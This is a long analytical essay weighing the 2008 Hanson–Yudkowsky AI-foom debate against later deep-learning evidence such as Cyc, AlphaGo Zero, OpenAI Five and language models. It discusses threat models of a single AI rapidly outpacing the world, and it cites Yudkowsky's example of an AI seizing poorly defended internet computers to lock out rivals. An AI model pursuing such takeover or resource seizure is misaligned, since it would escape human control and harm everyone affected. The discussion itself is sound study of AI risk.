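# Who was right in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff? Verdicts after deep learning

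## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2008

The AI-foom debate was an exchange in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They disagreed about whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Neither was thinking of the large neural networks that arrived in the following decade, but people on both sides have since cited those networks as evidence for their side.

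In 2008 the two shared a blog, Overcoming Bias. After a first round in June, they debated there from 12 November to mid-December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. On 29 June 2011 they debated in person for ninety minutes at Jane Street, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript, along with a long summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky on how an intelligence explosion might unfold.

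Hanson had some background in physics and philosophy and nine years in computer research, but he based his argument on the economics of growth because thousands of researchers had already tried its concepts on real cases. Yudkowsky reasoned from how evolution and minds work. He thought a self-improving AI would be too new to predict by extending past growth curves, and that the best anyone could do was think through the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions.

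### What "foom" meant

On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that at some point in the development of AI we are likely to see "a fast, local increase in capability", or "AI go FOOM". By fast he meant hours or weeks, not years or decades. By foom he meant an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to produce in a short time technology that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom). By local he meant within one system. At Jane Street he used a borrowed phrase for this, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team adds a few deep insights of its own to the published science and builds a program clever enough to reprogram itself. Each improved version is then better at making the next improvement.

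The time scale was looser than the definition suggests. Ten days later Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret that long, though with difficulty. Hanson also took the claim to be growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, or roughly sixty doublings, within about a week. Yudkowsky disowned that figure. He expected people to spend some years pushing the AI up to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude (a hundredfold to a millionfold) before it reached nanotechnology, and by more afterwards. Anyone scoring the prediction therefore has to choose a version of it, though in every version one system ends up far ahead of everything else.

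Both men thought a sudden AI takeoff was possible, but Hanson thought it much less likely. On 18 November he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. He told the Jane Street audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody should be working on it.

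The tenfold difference in their probabilities mattered for how to make AI safe. If one AI can outdo everybody else combined, its goals determine what happens next, so Yudkowsky saw little choice but to work out those goals, with something close to proof, before anyone switched it on. Hanson expected developers, insurers, courts and competitors to do much of the restraining, as they do with other dangerous property. He compared AIs to pit bulls, which people should be free to raise only if they can pay for the damage. Yudkowsky replied, in a point that later retellings tend to omit, that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group won't race ahead of humans. Hanson could therefore be right about the shape of takeoff and the outcome could still be unsafe.

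### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the November round with a hypothetical investment pitch. Some tools help improve other tools, and sometimes a set of them improves together in a burst. He asked readers to imagine a firm called UberTool that has found such a set. The firm would spend millions repeatedly using its tools to improve one another, and would keep the results to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The potential gain is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, and Hanson asked what it would take to convince readers that the chance was even tiny.

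Hanson then offered a real candidate, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to raise human intelligence, with a team that would build tools, use them to build better ones, and repeat. He had a skilled team and the right technology, decades early. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. If a small group could get ahead of everyone else by using tools to improve tools, Engelbart's should have. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

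Hanson was interested in why. He doubted that Engelbart had lacked some key idea, or that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. He argued that useful tools need a few key insights and then "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users and which a small team can't supply alone. He asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, should be any different.

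Yudkowsky found the comparison of a computer mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", but he answered it with arithmetic. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into dealing with the typewriter, a tool he expected to bring a 20% gain would bring only 2%, because the hard part of the work happens in the writer's brain, which a word processor can't rewrite. And if a team produces only 1% of the progress it depends on and gets the rest from the outside world, a 50% boost to its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent, too little to stand out from the noise. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron sets off less than one more on average.

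Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that UberTool would fail as long as humans did the thinking. But he argued that the outcome would be different if the tool "was itself a mind" and could take over more and more of the intellectual work that the outside world now does. He wrote that a concentrated foom requires the project to absorb as much as possible of whatever is driving its progress. One can check this condition by asking how much of the work that advances an AI project happens inside it and how much comes from everybody else.

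### Both men expected speed

Yudkowsky noted that most people who objected to his scenario objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". People often misremember the debate as fast against slow, with Yudkowsky predicting an explosion and Hanson a long, gradual climb.

Hanson also thought economic growth could speed up dramatically, and had set out his reasoning earlier that year in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. For most of the past seven thousand years, the world's output doubled about every 900 years. Then, within a few centuries, the doubling time fell to about 15 years, making growth about sixty times faster. He saw similar jumps further back, when humans appeared and when farming began. If another jump followed the same pattern, he expected the economy to double every week to a month. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* reproduces his timetable for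 a jump as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. Output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal, and two years after that it might have grown a millionfold. He was unsure, though, and when asked, he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue roughly as before. He also thought that working copies of human brains, run on computers, were a more likely cause of the next jump than hand-written AI.

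Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to bring growth beyond anything in history, but they disagreed about who would have it. Hanson expected a global takeoff, in which many firms and systems speed up together by trading with and copying one another, while Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which one firm or system pulls far ahead of the rest.

The motion at Jane Street was about the share of the world that first movers would control. It held that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". Hanson opposed the motion by going through the precedents. Edinburgh did well from industrialising early but did not take over the world, and northern Europe, which came closer, still depended on trade and could not stop others from copying it. He reckoned that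 the first farmers, who spread out and took territory, ended up with about the same share as the neighbours who copied them and interbred with them. Only the first humans displaced nearly all their rivals, who could neither copy them nor be of much use to them. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a local outcome becomes more likely if a single project speeds up while everyone else's pace stays the same.

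Before the June 2011 debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32. Hanson said he had "won", but added that the result was probably weak evidence about him, since contrarians usually gain in such debates. It is also weak evidence about AI, because 20 fewer people voted the second time. One reader pointed out in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), a LessWrong discussion of the event, that this drop was much larger than the six-vote swing between the two men. The moderator, who called his own tally highly unscientific, attributed the drop to people becoming undecided. Hanson said that was good, and that they should be undecided.

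### What lets a leader pull away

On 16 November 2008, Hanson tried to list what generally makes a leader's advantage large or small, which matters if the dispute is about how far ahead the leader gets. He imagined several firms racing to build the next lawnmower or cell phone, and asked how much better the best one would be than the second best or the average.

Several factors widen the gaps between competitors. One is what Hanson called lumpy design, in which quality depends on a few crucial choices and whoever gets them right is well ahead. Leads are smaller when quality depends on thousands of small choices, because everybody gets some right and some wrong. Leads also grow when past wins help a firm win again, or when a valuable resource is easy to seize and defend, so the first to arrive keeps it. Gaps are also wider when rivals start with unequal resources or work for a long time before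 anyone compares results.

Other factors narrow the gaps between competitors. Information leaks let firms learn about their rivals' work, and the more they learn, the more they copy from the best. Shared standards make the leaks useful, because a trick discovered on one design will work on another. Firms also share in each other's success when they buy parts from each other or own stakes in each other. Antitrust action can limit how far a winner gets ahead, and separate niches let several competitors survive. With more competitors, the best is closer to the second best but further above the average.

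Hanson used this list to interpret history. One form of life seems to have wiped out every other on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, partly through shared standards, and thought this was a good sign.

Yudkowsky accepted every item and added several, among them these:

- **Structure variance.** Competitors with different designs will differ more in how well they do, and may have fewer standards in common.
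- **Recursivity.** This is the speed at which what a competitor produces becomes an input to its own next round.
- **Shared values and smooth payoffs.** Rivals who want the same things, and who expect modest gains rather than a single grand prize, are more likely to share what they know. Engelbart had every reason to share the mouse with fellow scientists. Two AI projects with different values might have no such reason.
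- **Exclusivity.** Many people can use one good design, but an AI that takes over the internet's poorly defended computers can keep other AIs off them.

He said he focused mostly on the first few of these and on recursivity, the way past wins feed future ones, and that they explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson added many of the suggestions to his list, but he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would gain more from past wins than teams of human toolmakers do. Much of the disagreement is in this exchange. The list gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so two people can accept every entry and still reach estimates of under 1% and over 10%.

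### The systems that came instead

In November 2008, Hanson summarized what he and Yudkowsky agreed on, naming two feasible routes to machine intelligence, writing it by hand and copying human brains. A few weeks later, Yudkowsky recalled being asked whether he was using neural networks and answering, "I think emphatically not." He objected to building a mind without understanding how it worked. Because AI has since been developed with neural networks, every later verdict on the debate depends on them.

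A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. A large network has hundreds of billions of weights or more, all set by training rather than by hand. The weights start out random. The training program gives the network an example, measures the error in its answer, and calculates for every weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error. It then moves each weight a tiny step in that direction. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η sets the step size. After many repetitions, the network gives good answers to examples it wasn't trained on, though its makers often can't say how.

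A pretrained model is a network that has gone through this process on a very large body of data before anyone adapts it to a particular job. For a language model, the data are mostly text, and the network learns by guessing the next word or piece of a word across trillions of words. Guessing well requires grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, so the weights end up storing some of what people have written in compressed form. Developers then train the model further, to answer questions or write software. The result is a file of numbers that anyone who obtains it can copy.

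The debate's two main terms, architecture and content, are hard to apply to such a model. Architecture, the general design by which a system learns and reasons, takes up fairly little code. Content, Hanson's word for the knowledge, skills and useful detail held inside a design, fills the enormous file of weights. A simple, general learning method produced that file, which resembles Yudkowsky's view, but it did so by learning from a vast amount of human writing, which is closer to Hanson's.

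### Six claims to judge

The debate involved several claims that can be true or false separately, so a single verdict would have to average over them. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn scored the debate item by item in 2023, in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The positions Hanson and Yudkowsky took between 2008 and 2011 fall fairly naturally into six groups.

| Claim about | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
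| Human content | An AI becomes capable mainly by inheriting a huge stock of human knowledge. | The ability to learn counts for most, and a well-designed mind needs much less data than a human does. |
| Generality | "Intelligence" is a name for a vast range of abilities, which improve piece by piece. | An AI that could replace a human in one demanding job, such as biology research, could learn many others. |
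| Compute | Most successes in AI come when cheaper hardware lets people run old methods harder. | Design matters far more, and even a 1996 desktop computer might be enough for a roughly human-level mind. |
| Sharing | Developers will settle on common standards and pass improvements around. | AIs with different designs will find it very hard to exchange what they have learned. |
| One project's lead | Leaks, copying and trade keep rivals close. | The first prototype that really works will have a very large advantage. |
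| Self-improvement | Growth has always had feedback loops, and they usually add up to a steady exponential. | An AI that redesigns itself will either stall or explode. |

Some of these claims depend on each other. Hanson was confident that nobody would get far ahead, largely because he thought a mind needs more detailed knowledge than any single team can gather, and that teams can share what they gather, so a small project working alone would get nowhere. His case is weaker if either premise is wrong. But one claim can also be right while another is wrong. Yudkowsky could be right that one general learner beats a collection of specialists and wrong that its first owner keeps the advantage. He could also be right about the feedback loop and still lose the Jane Street motion, if AI enormously sped up AI research at five rival companies at once.

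## Whether AI would need accumulated human knowledge

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their Jane Street debate on whether a mind's power comes mainly from how much it knows. Hanson described the human brain as a vast pool of resources, some of them millions of years old and some cultural. He said machines were far behind and expected them to stay behind unless people found a way to pass these resources on. He thought a computer in a basement that had to rediscover everything for itself would have no chance. He compared a mind to New York, which is a good city because of the thousands of useful things in it. Hardly anyone would move to a new city in the desert that had better-placed roads and subways but lacked those things.

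Yudkowsky answered by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have skills that people lack, such as using a branch to pull ants out of an anthill, but they don't do better than humans in any science. Their brains have almost the same areas as human brains, though some are smaller. He concluded that a fairly modest change in design had let one species produce knowledge far faster than evolution ever had. Hanson agreed that something had changed, but thought it was the ability to pass on culture, which let people accumulate knowledge over many generations. He said that if a group of people with somewhat better brains went to live alone in a forest, everybody else would still outcompete them.

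Yudkowsky then pointed out that Hanson needed more than the claim that minds require content: "There has to be no master trick to learning or producing content." A mind might need enormous knowledge and still acquire it quickly, if one general method can extract it from whatever is available. Yudkowsky expected something like this, and said an AI could cheat and "just download it from the Internet". Whether a powerful AI needs what people have learned is therefore a separate question from how hard that knowledge is to acquire, and the evidence since 2008 supports different answers to the two.

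### Cyc and the random labels

In 2008 the obvious test case was Cyc, a database of facts about the world that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his team had been writing by hand since the 1980s. To record that Bob is an engineer, someone links the entry for Bob to the entry for engineer through a relation meaning "works as". A program called an inference engine then chains such facts into proofs. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that by 2023 Lenat's company claimed 25 million of these statements.

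Before Cyc, Lenat had written Eurisko, a program that could modify some of its own rules. Eurisko improved itself for a while and then stalled, which Lenat put down to its lack of knowledge. Hanson found this plausible. In "I Heart Cyc", posted on 1 December 2008, he gave the lesson as "architecture is overrated". He argued that AIs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge, so people should enter it by hand until the system had enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. He admired how large and well integrated the Lenat team's collection was, and he expected other serious AI projects to import it if knowledge mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat thought. He didn't think Cyc was close to a human mind. It held only a small fraction of common sense, which he took as a reason to expect human-level AI to be a long way off.

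Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a supposed AI by replacing all the English names inside it with random labels and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play just as well. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic. But once "Paris", "capital of" and "France" were random strings, nothing would connect them to any city or country, because the meaning had come from the people reading the labels. In another post that day, he compared such hand-entered knowledge to "a tape recorder playing back human words".

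Hanson called this a terrible test. He replied that conversation is a way of acting on the world, and that you couldn't converse either if someone replaced every word you heard or spoke with a random one, no matter what you knew. He added that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability for AI researchers to work on first.

A language model's result on this test depends on when the labels are shuffled. Software converts text into numbers before a model receives it, with one arbitrary number for each word or piece of a word. If someone shuffled the numbers before training, the model would be just as capable, because it learns how the numbers relate to one another from the way people use the words. If someone shuffled them after training, the model would produce gibberish, as Hanson said a person would. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc's labels got their meaning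 from its readers. But a machine can learn a great deal from words alone, provided it has enough of them in the contexts where people used them.

By 2011 Hanson had partly retreated. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that Cyc was supposed to take off once it had lots of knowledge, that it hadn't taken off, and that the idea had been "incrementally more and more falsified". Hanson still found the system impressive and said that nobody had ever known how much knowledge would be enough. In his written summary that July, he conceded that Cyc had much content and still didn't learn fast. He wrote that perhaps it needed more, or perhaps Lenat had sought the wrong content or format. He also cited an essay by Peter Norvig, an AI researcher at Google, for the point that masses of data beat elegant theories, which is much closer to what later worked.

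1a3orn gave this item to Yudkowsky with little hesitation, since modern systems don't need Cyc's facts and far exceed its abilities. That verdict seems right about Cyc but weaker on whether AI needs accumulated human knowledge, because Lenat's team was testing one particular way of getting knowledge into a machine.

### What a baby is born knowing

A few days after praising Cyc, Hanson wrote that the idea of creating human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". He argued that nobody could build a working cell, ecosystem or economy that way either, because these need a lot of good content as well as a good structure.

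This looks like a flat denial of what AI developers have since done, unless it is read with Hanson's explanation in the comments. Yudkowsky asked him there whether a human baby gets raw data fed into the right architecture, or data that its parents have already processed. Hanson replied that a baby certainly gets raw data and has a good architecture, but that its genes also contain a lot of information about which patterns to expect and attend to. He added that parents then direct its attention to useful things, "and of course we just tell them lots of stuff too".

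Yudkowsky said this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that he would build in less at the start. Evolution did some of the work for the baby, and programmers would do part of that work for an AI by writing in basic rules of inference, such as updating beliefs on evidence. The AI would do the rest as it developed. Hanson replied that people misunderstood what he meant by information. He meant any content within an architecture that "helps you focus attention well", rather than facts such as Paris being the capital of France. He was happy to build in the rules of inference too, but thought they wouldn't get an AI very far, and that it would still have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

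The broad definition makes Hanson's premise very hard to refute. Every successful learner has something in it that directs its attention well, and if a programmer put it there, Hanson can count it as content. At Jane Street, he said that he would call most of what fills a head content, while Yudkowsky might call it architecture. But the claim about inheriting human heritage can be tested by building a system that gets good at a hard task without inheriting what people know about it, as someone did in 2017.

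### AlphaGo Zero

People have studied the board game Go for thousands of years. In March 2016, a version of AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. That version began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. In *AlphaGo Zero*, published on 18 October 2017, Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced a successor that had no human games to learn from. They wrote that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable, and that AI researchers had long wanted to do without it.

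Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it worked. A single neural network takes in the position on the board and its recent history. It puts out a list of probabilities *p*, one for each possible move, and a number *v*, its estimate of who will win. Before each move the program searches ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, spending most of them on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far in the search. The search produces a better list of probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from that. At the end of the game the rules determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

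*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π·log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner was wrong. The second is large when the probabilities it first assigned to moves differed from those the search produced. The third penalizes very large weights. The network starts with random weights, so play in the first games is nearly random. As training improves the network, the next search becomes stronger, which gives the network better targets, and the cycle repeats.

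After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, running on 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48. During training it rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favoured variations that were previously unknown. It was oddly slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

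The DeepMind team also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves from a large collection of human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. This is a good comparison because Master used the same algorithm and kind of network but started from human games and used human-designed features. The design of the network also mattered a lot. Switching to a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

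In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky wrote that centuries of human Go knowledge, with its tactics, opening theory and experts teaching children from an early age, had been "entirely discarded", and the program had got better. He understood Hanson to have argued that the need for this kind of accumulated knowledge would keep an AI from gaining ability rapidly. He thought the result supported what he recalled saying in the debate, that human intelligence and human skills were "crap". He admitted that AlphaGo Zero was plainly not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself.

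Hanson replied that computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools with superhuman performance for decades, such as methods for sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had never denied that a good architecture can matter a great deal for a single narrow task. But he argued that people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, in which the mass of detail matters more than the few main ideas. He didn't see how finding one more tool could be much evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough. Better evidence would come from systems that were both strong and broad, which arguably included the human brain and would include artificial systems once they reached that level.

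Yudkowsky was clearly right about Go itself. The DeepMind team directly tested the value of human game records, and the program did better without them. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did have: the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board and the fact that a position plays the same when rotated or reflected. The rules let the program create millions of games and learn the true result of each one without any contact with the outside world. Nobody has a set of rules like that for treating patients or running a company, so it is harder to say how far the result applies beyond Go.

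Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection. He wrote that Hanson might now say the real world contains facts that are very hard to learn, even for a mind that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. In that case, Yudkowsky argued, people should write the assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because the world would end if it was false. Hanson didn't really address this in his reply. He argued from how complicated software usually is rather than from how hard the facts are to learn.

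### StarCraft and Dota

Later game-playing systems seemed to support the opposite conclusion. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, neither DeepMind's program for StarCraft II nor OpenAI's for Dota 2 could learn without starting from human data. Both games are more like the real world than Go is, because they move fast and players see only part of the map. 1a3orn counted this as "an iota of evidence" for something like Hanson's view.

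The claim about Dota doesn't match OpenAI's own account. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) says that OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, trained on games against itself, 80% of them against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The paper describes no initial stage of copying human players. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

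Human knowledge still got in by other routes. The team wrote rules by hand for the order in which characters bought items and abilities, and for a few other decisions. Because wins in a 45-minute game are too rare to learn from easily, they also gave the program credit along the way for things like collecting resources. They chose these rewards based on their own familiarity with the game, and Berner and colleagues say the rewards were important for successful training. They also limited play to 17 of the game's 117 characters. All of this is much closer to what Hanson told Yudkowsky he meant by content, something that points the learner's attention in a useful direction, than to a record of how people play.

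The team's own experience also helped. After ten months of training and more than twenty major changes to the system, they started again from scratch with the final design. Training the new program took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and it won over 98% of its games against the old one. The new program benefited from everything the engineers had learned about training it, though it inherited nothing from the old program's play.

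The audit is better supported on StarCraft. Berner and colleagues describe DeepMind's program as using statistics from recordings of human games during training to handle decisions such as what to build and in what order. So human play did help in one of the two games. Neither case is strong evidence, because engineers with a deadline will use whatever help is available, whether or not they need it.

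### Learning from what people wrote

In 2017 Hanson asked for evidence from artificial systems that were both strong and broad, and language models are the first that fit. Their developers train them on "a significant fraction of all written human content", as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put it in 2023. Choosing the mixture takes skill in deciding how much of it should be computer code, how many languages to include, and whether scientific papers are worth more than programmers' questions and answers. The paper on PaLM 2, a 2023 Google language model, lists 18 people as working on the data, more than it lists for the architecture.

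1a3orn thought this earned Hanson a fraction of a point if language models mattered more for future general intelligence than systems like AlphaGo Zero. 1a3orn called that "a genuinely uncertain 'if'". As of December 2026, the condition looks much more likely to hold, since the strongest general-purpose AI systems are language models. Hanson should therefore get more than a fraction of a point. He said that AI "just won't happen without a whole lot of content", and these models were trained on the largest collection of content anyone had ever put together.

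But perhaps developers use human text because so much of it is easily available, and a better method could manage with far less. We can partly test this by looking at training that doesn't rely on human answers.

The main method of this kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer gives a language model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and a program marks them right or wrong. Training then makes the kind of reasoning found in the successful attempts more likely, without anyone having to write out a solution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach to reduce the need for human examples, and how patterns of reasoning emerged that no one had programmed. The method works much like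 AlphaGo Zero, with the answer-checker in place of the rules of Go.

The starting point is different. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, while DeepSeek began with a model that had already learned from human text. Researchers disagree about how much the second stage adds to the first, and much of the argument turns on a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *q* on each independent try, then

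pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem on 1% of tries has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeds, is about 92%. In a sense the model can already solve the problem, but unreliably. If its success rate is zero, more tries won't help. So if training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@*k* unchanged when *k* is large, it has made the model more reliable without letting it solve anything new.

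*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study that found this pattern. Standard training on checkable answers often improved the model's first try without widening the range of problems it could solve given many tries, and sometimes narrowed that range. The model learns from its own successes, so it learns nothing from problems it never solves, which are the ones where it most needs to learn something new. Training also makes its attempts more alike, so an approach that used to work now and then can disappear. The paper proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training that gives the model a foothold on problems it can't yet solve, rather like the parents in Hanson's argument directing a child's attention.

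*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that a model can build new abilities by getting better at simple steps that it can already sometimes do. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete all ten about 60% of the time, without having learned any new step. Both findings can be true, since the first describes what the standard recipe often does and the second describes how new abilities can arise when the model can already do the steps some of the time. Either way, the model first learned those steps from people.

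Some researchers have gone further and removed the human-written problems as well. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both sets the tasks and solves them, and it earns rewards for solving tasks and for setting ones that are hard but learnable. The tasks are small programming puzzles, so a computer can check the answers by running the code. The model writes all of its own training examples, which makes this a strict form of synthetic data. But "zero data" describes only this stage of training. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested the method on two existing models from Alibaba's Qwen family, which had already learned from large amounts of human-written code and text.

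AI has now gone beyond existing human knowledge in some areas, most clearly in mathematics, where in 2026 it proved conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. So human knowledge is not an upper limit on what these systems can do. This is an important point in Yudkowsky's favor, because his fear was always about what happens above the human level. But AI first passed that limit in a field where a computer can check the answer, and the systems that did so had learned mathematics from people.

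### Was each man half right?

Hanson was mostly right that AI would need human content, and Yudkowsky was mostly right that nobody would have to type it in.

Hanson predicted that content would matter, but he also backed a particular way of supplying it and called the alternative a fantasy. The best defence of that remark is that people have already sorted the world into words, explanations and arguments when they write text for the internet, and developers sort that text again before using it, so it isn't raw data like the light falling on a camera. On that reading, training a language model is one way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and Hanson's claim about heritage was a better forecast than his dismissal of the alternative. Even so, the learning method is simple and general, and in 2008 he gave no sign of expecting such a method to achieve so much.

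Yudkowsky described the route quite well when he said an AI could download the knowledge it needed. But he saw this as a shortcut for a mind that could already think, whereas language models are created by training on downloaded text. He also expected a well-designed AI to need less data than a person, but language models need far more than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Better methods could still change that, and if they do, the score on this item should change too.

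Human knowledge turned out to be easy to copy, and this matters most for the larger dispute about takeoff. As Hanson said, a large community did have to produce the knowledge that a mind needs. But once it was online, a single company could collect much of it, and so could its competitors. Needing this knowledge has therefore held back well-funded projects less than Hanson supposed, though the knowledge hasn't given any one project much of an advantage either.

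His argument holds up better for knowledge that nobody has written down. 1a3orn's examples include how to swing an axe, how to calm a crying baby and how to run a large team of researchers. An AI company can't download this knowledge, so it has to get it from practice or from the people and firms that already have it, who may want something in return.

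## Whether one simple architecture would learn many kinds of work

In July 2020, people trying out GPT-3, a new language model from OpenAI, found that it could write a small working app from a short description. OpenAI had trained one large neural network to predict text from the internet, including some computer code, without adding any special machinery for writing apps. On Twitter, Yudkowsky claimed "this case and trend" as a substantial victory for his model of AI over Hanson's, because nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically on this problem. He asked whether Hanson disputed that the evidence favored Yudkowsky's model.

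An update is a change in how likely someone thinks a theory is after seeing new evidence. Its size depends on how much better one theory predicted the evidence than the other:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | Yudkowsky's model) ÷ P(evidence | Hanson's model)

If GPT-3 was three times as likely under Yudkowsky's model as otherwise, someone who had given that model a 1% chance should now give it about 3%. Hanson could therefore have accepted that GPT-3 was evidence for that model and still changed his mind very little.

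Ten months earlier, Hanson had explained why demonstrations didn't persuade him much, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with a group that studies the future of AI. He listed earlier AI booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Each time, he said, people had mainly pointed to demos of things no machine had done before. He wanted to know whether the latest demos stood out from the earlier ones. He granted that AlphaGo was a bigger jump than steady progress would produce, but thought computing had seen similar jumps over the previous seventy years. He also said that researchers in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything, because they hadn't appreciated how varied other tasks were.

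This argument works better against AlphaGo than against GPT-3. A Go program can only play Go, so one has to guess whether its method will carry over to other work. GPT-3 required less guessing, because the same weights that wrote the app could also translate, answer trivia questions and continue a story, though often badly. In 2017 Hanson had asked for evidence from systems that were both strong and broad. GPT-3 was broad but not yet strong, so in 2020 it was reasonable to count it as evidence for Yudkowsky and to disagree about how much weight it deserved.

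### "The Eliezer side of Eliezer"

Yudkowsky made a bolder version of the claim on 5 September 2021, in an online conversation with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo about whether abilities that look separate tend to arrive together. Yudkowsky said that Hanson had expected AI to need training in many specific areas that didn't generalize, and hadn't thought something like GPT-3 should exist. He said the truth had turned out to be on "the Eliezer side of Eliezer", much further from Hanson's view than his own had been.

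Yudkowsky recalled an argument he had made to Hanson in the original debate. Humans have a visual cortex for seeing and a cerebellar cortex for coordinating movement, but they design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". None of our ancestors needed to design a car, so evolution can't have built a part of the brain for it. The ability must come from machinery that evolved for other purposes, so a mind doesn't need a separate part for every job. Yudkowsky also argued that anyone who trains a system to be very good at driving red cars will get one that can drive blue cars, whether they want it or not, because the two problems have so much in common.

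Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. He also thought it counted somewhat against Yudkowsky's belief that the ability to reason is closely tied to pursuing goals in the world, since GPT-3 could do some reasoning but showed little sign of having goals.

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn searched the 2013 book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" to check whether Yudkowsky had really made the car-design argument, and didn't find it. The words appear only in other arguments. Yudkowsky compares intelligence to an automobile, a machine with a design and a function, after Hanson has compared it to New York. He mentions the 52 major areas on each side of the cerebral cortex to argue that the brain isn't all that complicated. The closest match is a question he asked at Jane Street: if intelligence is really many separate abilities, why did one species get good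 at everything, instead of twenty species each getting good at something different? The question also suggests that abilities come as a package, but it is about species and doesn't mention parts of the brain. The book prints only some of the comments on the original posts, so he may have made the car-design argument somewhere else.

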